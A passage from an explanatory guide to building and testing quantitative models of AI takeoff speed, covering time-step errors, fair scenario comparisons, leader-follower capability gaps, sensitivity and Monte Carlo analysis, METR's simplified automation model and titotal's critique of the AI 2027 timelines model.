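Halving the step roughly halves the error, which suggests that the answer is converging. It converges to 5.41 months instead of 5.50 because the two versions use the 0.375 months differently. In the spreadsheet, 0.375 months is the full length of the first doubling, while in the time-step program it is the doubling time at the moment of AGI, which shrinks slightly during the first doubling. The three-day difference is harmless and isn't a bug.

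The error becomes much worse when the equation leads to infinity. Take the growth equation with m = 2 and k = 1:

dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1

The exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A program with a time step of 0.1 replaces A with A + 0.1 × A² at each step. A is 1.1 after one step and 1.221 after two. After ten steps, when it should be infinite, it is only 6.1.

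| Time | Exact value | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 9.6 |

Here, halving the step raises the answer at t = 1 from 6.1 to 9.6, and it would keep rising with every further halving, without settling. When this happens, the true solution may have no finite value there. The program runs past that point without a warning. With steps of 0.1, it gives a capability of about 16,000 at t = 1.5, where the equation has no solution.

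Moving forward by doublings avoids the problem. The first doubling of A takes 0.5 units of time, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 and the time is 0.999, exactly on the true curve. Ten equal time steps had only reached 6.1. A program that has to use time steps should shorten them as progress speeds up and stop at a stated capability. METR's program has a similar cut-off. It ends each run once AI can do 99.9999 per cent of research tasks, the point at which its formula multiplies human labour by a million.

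Fixed steps are sometimes appropriate, though. Ord treats A² in fixed steps as a model in its own right, in which each step is one trip round the feedback loop. If a company could put improvements to use only once every 0.1 units of time, the right answer would be 6.1, not infinity. A modeller should therefore decide what the step represents. If it is only there to make the calculation easier, it should be short enough that halving it doesn't change the results in any important way. If it represents the generation time, its length should be based on evidence.

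## Comparing scenarios

Once the arithmetic is right, the modeller can change the inputs, rerun the spreadsheet and compare the results. The scenarios have to differ in only one known way. If one has an earlier AGI date, stronger feedback and faster hardware growth than another, nobody can tell which of these shortened the takeoff.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Every scenario should start from the same baseline, in which AI does not speed up research. Under this baseline, software in the small model keeps doubling every three months after AGI, so the 20 doublings to superintelligence take 60 months. The modeller then adds one mechanism at a time, keeping the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence fixed.

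The effect of a mechanism can depend on what else is in the model. Without an initial speed-up, raising the returns to research (r) from 1 to 1.2 shortens the takeoff from 60 months to 44. With an eightfold speed-up, the same change shortens it from 7.5 months to 5.5. The reductions are 16 months and two months, but both are 27 per cent, so it helps to report ratios as well as months.

The modeller should also choose the outputs before the first run, because it is tempting to pick the most dramatic one afterwards. Four outputs cover most questions:

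- the AGI date
- the takeoff duration
- the peak speed, meaning the fastest pace of software progress compared with the pace before AGI
- the capability gap between the leading company and a follower when the leader reaches superintelligence

### Burtsev's comparison

Burtsev follows these rules closely in his main comparison. Capability, x, runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. It grows at the rate

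dx/dt = (1/24) × (1 − x)² × e^Φ

where time is in years. The term (1 − x)² represents rising difficulty. At AGI, research is a quarter as productive as today, and at superintelligence it is 4 per cent as productive. The last term is the boost from AI. Φ starts at zero, and each small rise in capability adds

gain × share that survives × rise in capability

The gain is how strongly better AI would help research if none of that help were lost. Some is always lost, for example when an AI's idea fails evaluation or never gets into the next model. The share that survives rises from 50 per cent at the start to 99 per cent by AGI. Each improvement starts helping research after half a year.

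Burtsev changes only the gain. Times are in years from 2026.

| Scenario | Gain | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.3 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The AGI date moves much less than the superintelligence date because AI's boost to research takes time to build up. For most of the time before AGI, AI gives little help. By the time capability passes AGI, the boost is large, and it applies to the stretch that would otherwise have been slowest. Once the improvements up to AGI have taken effect, research goes about 3.7 times as fast with a gain of 3 and about 650 times as fast with a gain of 15.

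Even modest feedback makes a large difference. In the smooth scaling scenario, it brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, although progress never becomes self-amplifying. With a gain of 3, the gap shrinks by 60 years, even though the loop is self-amplifying only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI.

In the fastest scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI. That gap is shorter than the half-year delay before an improvement starts to help research, so AI's boost to research during the transition comes entirely from improvements made before AGI.

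The 72-year starting point also depends heavily on the assumed difficulty curve. If difficulty rose with (1 − x) instead of its square, and AGI still took 24 years, the gap without feedback would be about 32 years.

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050, the median in a survey of 205 experts. Several of the forecasts described earlier put AGI much sooner. Halving the 24 years would halve every time in the top row, to 12, 48 and 36 years. The times in the other rows would not halve exactly, because the half-year delay would stay the same.

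### Adding hardware limits and several laboratories

In these scenarios, there is always enough hardware to run the AI. In a variant of the scenario with a gain of 3, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year.

If the supply at AGI is eight times what AGI needs, hardware never causes a delay and the gap stays at 11.8 years. If it is only twice what AGI needs, his settings imply a gap of about 15.6 years. At three-quarters of what AGI needs, AGI itself arrives about a year late and the gap grows to 18.4 years.

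The limit would affect the fastest scenario much more. With the same hundredfold requirement, a 0.45-year transition is possible only if, when AGI arrives, the world already has about 90 times as much computing power as AGI needs. Burtsev calls the hundredfold figure illustrative, but a modeller who thinks the requirement is large can't accept the bottom row of the table without explaining where the chips would come from.

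Another variant has several laboratories or countries that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.8 units of further improvement in itself and 0.3 units in the other. Neither is self-amplifying alone, but together they turn each unit into 1.1 units. Burtsev runs three such networks, and the table shows the years until the first member reaches each threshold.

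| Network | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The global competition scenario reaches AGI first, but the open ecosystem scenario reaches superintelligence first. Someone who had not chosen in advance which output to compare could call either one the fastest.

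This comparison is weaker than the first because the networks differ in several ways at once. The open ecosystem has 20 per cent less research effort than the reference case and a half-year delay, while global competition has 20 per cent more effort and a one-year delay. The closed laboratories have a delay of 0.3 years, and their leader begins with stronger internal feedback than the single developer in the reference case. We therefore can't tell from the table how much openness itself shortens a takeoff. A modeller could measure this by changing only the amount of sharing and keeping effort, delay and internal feedback the same.

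### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates the time between milestones without using a growth equation. It first estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, assuming a fixed number of researchers and no new computing power. It then divides that time by an estimate of how many times faster AI would make the work.

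The forecast starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best programmer. The three later milestones resemble those of the AI Futures Model, and the superhuman AI researcher is again the closest match to AGI. But in this forecast, the superhuman coder and researcher must also be much faster than people and cheap enough to run in large numbers.

| Milestone | Speed-up from AI | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
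|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The 19 years come from a rule about cumulative research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field has done ten years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company and 15 when it matches the best, a 1.5-fold increase. They define the next gap as twice as large, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19.

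The speed-up estimates are based on small surveys and judgement. For the superhuman AI researcher, one method gave a speed-up of 417, which was rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so 25 was chosen. One of the surveys behind these figures had eight respondents, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The speed-up rises smoothly between milestones, so the calendar time is

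human-only time × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

where start and end are the two speed-ups. For the 19-year step, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10), or about 0.3 years. The 95-year step takes about 0.16 years.

The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year, but the 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Even that range excludes uncertainty about the speed-ups, which the simulation kept fixed. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their combined estimate for the 19-year step was one calendar year, compared with 0.3 years.

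### Human-only years and returns to research

Davidson and Houlden's simulation measures the distance to superintelligence in doublings of software and calculates each later speed-up from r and p. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance in years of human work and estimate the speed-up separately at each milestone. Their method can include skills that efficiency data don't measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are consistent with each other.

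The two methods look more alike when their results are in the same units. In the small model's base case, a fixed human workforce would need about 41 years for the 20 doublings, because each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last. At AGI, research with AI is eight times as fast as that workforce could manage. By superintelligence, it is about 500 times as fast as the same workforce would be on the problems that remain, which are harder by then.

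| | AI 2027 forecast | Small model's base case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only time from AGI to superintelligence | 114 years | 41 years |
| Speed-up at AGI | 25 | 8 |
| Speed-up at superintelligence | 2,000 | about 500 |
| Takeoff, using central values | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |

The equal durations are a coincidence. The AI 2027 forecast has almost three times as much work to do, but AI does it much faster. (The forecast's median dates are nine months apart, rather than 5.5, because its wide, lopsided ranges push the later dates back.)

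The main disagreement is about r. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their central guesses imply an r of about 4, while Davidson's estimate was 1.2. AI Futures later reported that the model had used 2.77 and 1.56 at different points.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that efficiency data understate r. Most estimates measure how much less computing a new method needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computing an old method needs to match a new result, and possibly no amount would be enough. For instance, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they consider that too little.

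The argument is reasonable, but it gives no number, and it is hard to measure how an old method would perform with vastly more computing power. The same group's newer AI Futures Model gives only a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff as fast as the AI 2027 median.

### A leader and a follower

A scenario with two companies can help estimate how much a lead of a few months is worth. In the small model, the follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, three months later, and learns nothing from the leader.

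Before AGI, software doubles every three months, so the follower is one doubling behind. After AGI, the leader speeds up while the follower continues at the old pace.

| Months since the leader's AGI | Leader's doublings past AGI | Follower's doublings past AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 5.5 | 20 | 7.4 | 12.6 |

When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is still three months behind, but the leader's software has doubled in efficiency about 12.6 times in those three months. It is now about 6,000 times as efficient as the follower's, up from twice as efficient. Ord warns that such a widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

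Adding one mechanism at a time shows where the gap comes from. AGI arrives on the same date in every row.

| Scenario | Takeoff in months | Peak speed | Gap in doublings when the leader reaches superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Eightfold speed-up at AGI, r = 1 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Base case, r = 1.2 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Base case with a ceiling 36 doublings away | 8.1 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

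Most of the gap comes from the jump in speed at AGI, so it would be large even if progress never accelerated afterwards. With the ceiling, the gap peaks at about nine doublings about four months after the leader reaches AGI, then shrinks because the leader slows down first.

A larger gap does not give the leader more time for safety work. If the leader stops, at AGI or at superintelligence, the follower catches up in three months. The leader could instead slow to about 65 per cent of full speed after AGI. It would then take 8.5 months instead of 5.5 to reach superintelligence, and would get there at the same time as the follower. If the leader slowed to half speed, the follower would overtake it six months after the leader reached AGI.

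Real leads may be longer than three months. Epoch AI found that the best models with publicly available weights trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In the base case, a four-month lag grows to a gap of 15.8 doublings. With a seven-month lag, the leader reaches superintelligence before the follower reaches AGI.

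### When the follower learns from the leader

The least realistic assumption in this example is that the follower learns nothing from the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and that China would then have no new ones to copy.

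*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff in which a follower advances through its own research and also closes about 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. Copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. Gan infers this share from the assumed lag and catch-up time, not from data.

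Copying would make a large difference in the small model too. If the follower also closes 10.6 per cent of the gap in doublings each month after the leader's AGI, it reaches AGI after about 1.6 months instead of three, and is about five doublings behind instead of 12.6 when the leader reaches superintelligence. Gan fitted the 10.6 per cent rate to a different capability scale, so this is only a rough test, but it suggests that a gap of 12.6 doublings is close to a worst case for a follower with equal resources.

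The gap and the catch-up time can also change separately. In Gan's model, if both sides pause, the capability gap stays the same while their stocks of chips keep growing. The time a follower would need to catch up by secretly restarting falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Including a follower can change which policy looks best. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI alone at full speed. A cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers that to 65 per cent. With a follower racing at full speed, the chance that either side causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent without the cap and 97 per cent with it. The cap slows the leader most at high capability, which gives the follower time to catch up while continuing its less safe development.

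## Finding which assumptions drive the result

Scenarios show what a particular change does. To rank the inputs by their effect on the result, the modeller needs a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs systematically and recording how much the result changes. The Pardee Center's *Sensitivity Run*, a help page for the forecasting program International Futures, recommends this for finding where a policy would have the most effect. In a takeoff model, it also shows which inputs are most worth measuring better.

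The examples here start from the small model's base case, without a ceiling or hardware growth. The initial speed-up (u) is 8, the returns to research (r) are 1.2, the labour-adjusted exponent (p) is 0.3, and superintelligence is 20 doublings past AGI. Takeoff then lasts 5.5 months.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input from the bottom of its range to the top while the others stay at their base values. With Davidson and Houlden's ranges, the results are:

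| Input | Range | Takeoff at the low end | Takeoff at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (u) | 2 to 32 | 22 months | 1.4 months |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | about 44 years | 2.6 months |
| Labour-adjusted exponent (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 6.4 months | 4.2 months |

Doubling u always halves the length of the takeoff. Tripling r shortens the takeoff by only about three months, but cutting r to a third adds more than 43 years.

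One reason is that the formula uses 1/r. Tripling r from 1.2 lowers 1/r by 0.56, but dividing r by three raises it by 1.67. Compounding then magnifies the difference. At r = 0.4, each doubling takes 37 per cent longer than the one before, so the 20th alone takes almost 12 years. Doublings get 14 per cent shorter each time at r = 3.6, but the first still takes 0.375 months. Takeoff would last about two months even if r were infinite.

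Someone who wants to know whether takeoff could last decades should therefore study the evidence for a low r, because whether r is 2 or 3 matters much less.

A one-at-a-time sweep can mislead because it tests only cases near one base case. The table makes p look unimportant because p controls how strongly r changes the pace, and at r = 1.2 there is little acceleration. If r is exactly 1, p has no effect, but if r is 0.4, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6 lengthens the takeoff from four years to about 9,500 years. A 9,500-year takeoff is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how badly the method can underrate an input.

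### Changing two inputs together

The modeller can find such interactions by varying two inputs at once and putting the results in a grid. Hardware growth and r are a good pair to test. If hardware grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it produces all 20 doublings of effective compute in 12 years even if software stops improving, so no takeoff can last longer than that, however low r is.

In this table, new chips count towards the superintelligence threshold but don't speed up research.

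| r | Takeoff without hardware growth | Takeoff with hardware growth | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44 years | 4.4 years | 39 years |
| 0.6 | 38 months | 23 months | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 12.8 months | 11.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 5.4 months | 4 days |
| 3.6 | 2.6 months | 2.6 months | a few hours |

Hardware matters most where recursive improvement is weak. At r = 0.4, software takes three and a half years to double 12 times. The last eight doublings would take another 40 years from software alone, but hardware growth supplies most of them. At r = 3.6, the software doublings finish before the stock of chips has grown much. If new chips also run AI researchers and experiments, the takeoff at r = 0.4 shortens further, to about three years.

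A modeller who tested hardware only in the base case would conclude that it saves four days and might leave it out. That would be reasonable for someone confident that r is above 1, but the published estimates of r don't justify that confidence.

Grids soon become too large to read. Three values for each of eight inputs require 6,561 runs. A grid also doesn't show how likely each result is. The 44-year result takes up as much space in the table as the 5.5-month result, regardless of the evidence for each.

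### Changing everything at once

In a Monte Carlo run, the program draws a value for every input, calculates the takeoff and repeats this thousands of times. Davidson and Houlden use log-uniform distributions, in which equal multiples are equally likely. For example, u is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. A spreadsheet can draw all three inputs this way:

```
u = 2 × 16^RAND()
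r = 0.4 × 9^RAND()
p = 0.15 × 4^RAND()
```

RAND() returns a random number between 0 and 1. Each row of the spreadsheet puts a new set of draws into the takeoff formula.

With these distributions, the median takeoff is just over seven months. About 63 per cent of runs finish within a year, and the middle 80 per cent last between about 1.4 months and ten years. The average is more than 20 years because a few runs with a low r and a high p last for centuries or longer. The median and range are therefore again a better summary than the average.

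The runs can also show how much of the spread each input explains. Because the durations vary so widely, the calculation should use their logarithms:

1. Sort the runs by r and divide them into, say, 20 equal groups.
2. Calculate the average log duration in each group.
3. Divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all the log durations.

If r didn't matter, every group would have about the same average and the share would be close to zero. Here r explains roughly two-thirds of the spread and u a little under a fifth, while p alone explains only about 1 per cent. The remaining eighth or so comes from r and p acting together, an interaction the one-at-a-time sweep missed. Someone deciding whether to leave p out should count that share too.

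These percentages cover only the uncertainty the modeller put in. This version has no hardware growth, which would shorten the slowest runs, so r looks more important than it would in a fuller model. The spread also doesn't account for mistakes in the equations. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland's own inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved that date to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

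### Why median inputs don't give the median takeoff

The median takeoff is just over seven months, while setting every input to its median gives 5.5 months. Both figures are correct, and a smaller example with p fixed at 0.3 shows why they differ.

| | u = 2 | u = 8 | u = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | 174 years | 44 years | 11 years |
| r = 1.2 | 22 months | 5.5 months | 1.4 months |
| r = 3.6 | 10.2 months | 2.6 months | 0.6 months |

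If all nine cases are equally likely, the median takeoff is the fifth-longest, at 10.2 months. The case at the centre of the table has the sixth-longest takeoff, so it is shorter than the median.

A low r makes the takeoff so slow that even the largest speed-up can't bring it below 5.5 months. A high r has a weaker effect, and a low u can cancel it out. More than half of the combinations therefore give a slower takeoff than the base case. If r were the only uncertain input, the median r would give the median takeoff, because half of the draws would be slower and half faster. The median takeoff differs from the base case because each draw combines inputs with lopsided effects.

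Lifland and colleagues found a similar difference in their November forecast. Their simplest extrapolation of research taste puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it accounts for parameter uncertainty.

The distribution of AGI dates is also lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project explains that its forecast has this tail partly because growth in compute and human labour slows over time. If AGI doesn't arrive while these inputs are growing quickly, the remaining progress takes longer, so AGI that would have been moderately late arrives very late.

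A report that gives one headline duration should say whether it comes from a single run with median inputs or is the median of many runs.

### How the ranges create a ranking

An input can appear to have the largest effect simply because the modeller gave it a wide range. For each input, the next table shows the ratio of the longest takeoff to the shortest when that input varies across its range and the others stay at their base values.

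| Input | Davidson and Houlden's ranges | From half to double the base value | r limited to 1–1.5, others as in the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| r | 205 | 13 | 1.8 |
| p | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If someone were sure that r lies between 1 and 1.5, u would matter most, explaining about nine-tenths of the spread in a Monte Carlo run with this narrower range. Narrowing the range doesn't change the equations, so r's influence on the result partly reflects how little people know about r.

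It helps to report the first two columns separately, because changing every input by the same proportion shows how the equations respond, while realistic ranges show how much the present uncertainty matters. However, the effect of a 10 per cent change depends on how an input is expressed, so a modeller who uses β instead of r, or the logarithm of u instead of u, will get different results.

Rerunning the whole analysis with a second set of ranges is a good way to test the ranking. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports one Monte Carlo analysis of the Full Takeoff Model with 10,000 samples and another with a more aggressive distribution for the computing needed to automate all tasks. Comparing the two shows how much the forecast depends on that one assumption.

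*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also shows the effect of personal judgement. The three forecasters share a model, but each chooses their own parameters and then adjusts the output. Their dates for a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder all fall between January and June 2027, but their dates for a 90 per cent chance are April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Quoting only the early dates would hide most of the disagreement.

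An input with a fixed value can't appear in the ranking, and some inputs are fixed without anyone noticing. The AI Futures Model has a single measure of research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits this into two skills. One is picking small experiments whose gains carry over to large models, which is relatively easy to check. The other is judging whether a gain on the test has any real value, which is much harder.

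In ronbodkin's main scenario, AI's skill at the first improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and its skill at the second improves by 0.5. AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve by 3. The AI Futures Model in effect assumes that the two rates are equal, so varying its existing inputs could not have revealed this 20-month difference. The 0.5 is also an assumption, so the result mainly shows that the rate would be worth measuring.

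### Inputs that depend on each other

Most Monte Carlo runs draw each input independently, which can produce combinations that make no sense. In the small model, u should vary with p. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate of u, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^p, and faster thinking multiplies it by about another 5.5.

If the second factor stays constant, a p of 0.15 gives a u of about 9, and a p of 0.6 gives a u of about 42. The takeoff then ranges from 5.6 to 0.8 months, a sevenfold difference, compared with only 1.5-fold when p varied alone. Drawing p and u independently would therefore attribute much of p's effect to u.

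Dependence can also make a result more certain. As an example, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers how much more research each person at Anthropic got done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that they divide their time sensibly, and that AI doesn't help with their other work.

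Two quantities are unknown: how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and σ, which measures how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. The eightfold increase in code rules out most combinations of their values.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
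| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If extra code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up produces the same increase. Research output is nearly the same in both cases.

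Drawing the speed-up and σ independently would lose this information. Combining the lowest speed-up in the table with the lowest σ gives a 1.9-fold increase in research output, and combining the highest of each gives a 12-fold increase. Neither combination fits the reported amount of code.

The agreement is unusually close because eight is near e² (about 7.4), where the effects of small changes in σ cancel out. It also doesn't test the other assumptions. Kwa kept the original share of time spent coding at 50 per cent and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The σ = 1 formula raises 8 to the power of that share, so 30 per cent would give a 1.9-fold increase and 70 per cent a 4.3-fold increase. The original coding share matters far more than σ in this example, so varying σ alone would make the estimate look almost certain when it isn't.

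The code may also be less valuable than before. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote more lines for similar tasks, with a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version where AI speeds up simple code more than important code, research output then rises by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa still considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

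A forecaster can use an observation by discarding the simulations that don't match it. The AI Futures Project did this in November when it kept only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even if the inputs were independent at first, they are linked in the remaining simulations, because one with a low value for one input remains only if another input makes up for it. The forecaster should therefore keep each remaining set of inputs together, since combining the median of each input could describe a future that the observation rules out.

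### Eight parameters against 33

The simplified version of the AI Futures Model that Kwa published through METR in February 2026 is a good example of a full sensitivity analysis. It has eight parameters instead of 33, and two equations do most of the work:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets ten times as much human labour when f is 0.9. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute speed up research, and β is the difficulty exponent.

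In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads after that. More automation speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute and allows further automation.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
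| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the two exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Raising automation from 50 to 73 per cent requires 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 67 times as much if 1/v is 4.2. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses based on other models and on asking people.

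Three assumptions are deliberately conservative: AI never automates the last fraction of the work, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and time horizons have no built-in acceleration. A fourth is less conservative. METR's model combines labour and compute in Cobb-Douglas form, while the AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements, so a shortage of either one slows progress less in METR's model.

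The median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research is late 2032 in METR's summary, although its list of findings gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so Kwa uses it to forecast when AI will automate research, not how long takeoff will last.

METR's sensitivity test varies one input while drawing the others at random, then plots the median date. This improves on the usual one-at-a-time sweep because the result doesn't depend on a single base case, though it can still hide interactions between inputs. The difficulty exponent (β) and the slowness of automation delay the date most. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median to about 2034, and dates after 2036 require both inputs to be high.

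Labour's share matters surprisingly little. With mid-range values, α is about 0.21, so even 99 per cent automation multiplies the pace of research by only about 2.6 (100^0.21). Compute is also growing quickly, so reducing labour's share shifts weight to another rising input. If compute stopped growing, labour's share would probably matter much more.

METR considers the difficulty of measuring software progress one of the two main uncertainties. But the table gives software growth a single starting value, 5x per year, so the ranges don't directly include this uncertainty.

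The choice of distribution also makes late dates rare. METR draws the inputs independently from triangular distributions, which favour values near a peak. If the peak is in the middle of the range, an input falls in the top fifth of its range 8 per cent of the time. β and 1/v both do so in only 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent if the distributions were uniform. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That view therefore depends partly on how the program draws its inputs.

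In the larger AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to give this parameter a precise value, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about the parameter can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now give coding uplift more weight than the time horizon or revenue.

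METR's model leaves out the time horizon and starts from a guess about how much work AI already automates. This removes the most troublesome parameter, but the modeller still has to estimate how much better AI must become before it can do the remaining work. In the small model, that uncertainty is in v, one of the two inputs that matter most.

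## Testing whether a model deserves trust

A sensitivity analysis takes the equations for granted. A model can have correct arithmetic and carefully chosen ranges and still be wrong about how AI progress works. Four more tests can help to reveal this:

- The model reproduces past data that the modeller did not use to set its inputs.
- It predicts something before it happens, and does so better than a simple trend line.
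- Its conclusion survives a switch to another equation that fits the data equally well.
- A model that other people built differently, from other evidence, gives a similar answer.

A model can easily pass the first test by accident. The small model reproduces past software growth perfectly because the modeller entered that growth rate as an input. A fairer test sets the inputs from early data and compares the output with later data. In METR's original data, for example, the time horizon doubled about every seven months until 2024 and about every four months afterwards. Someone who had fitted the earlier trend would have predicted 11-fold growth over the next two years, while the faster pace gives 64-fold growth.

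### A curve that reached infinity on schedule

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and code. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) answered it point by point in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The simpler of the model's two methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, at 80 per cent reliability, and extended it to the length a superhuman coder would need. In about 45 per cent of simulations, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

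4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the target. The table shows how many months the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, assuming AI doesn't speed up research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
| 15 seconds | 18.9 | 85 | 39 |
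| 15 milliseconds | 28.8 | 130 | 43 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 48.8 | 219 | 45 |

With the accelerating curve, cutting the starting horizon 60-billion-fold delays the result by only 11 months. The forecast therefore hardly depends on how good AI is today, which makes it a poor extrapolation of AI's abilities.

Nearly half the simulations used this curve, and they tended to give the earliest dates, so it strongly influenced the median. Yet the program fixed the 10 per cent figure while drawing most other inputs at random. A ranking of the inputs would therefore have missed one of the most important numbers in the model.

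The model also failed to reproduce the past. When titotal ran it backwards, the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly. The model's estimate of the factor by which AI speeds up research fell below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had once slowed research down.

To test the choice of equation, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and both fitted the data too closely to choose between them. By 2030, the horizon reached infinity on one curve and a few months on the other.

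The model's second method was not much of an independent check. It began with RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering, and the write-up showed a curve fitted to the scores. But the simulation never used that curve's result. Each forecaster looked at it and entered their own date, and the program then extended the time horizon much as in the first method.

### What the authors changed and what they kept

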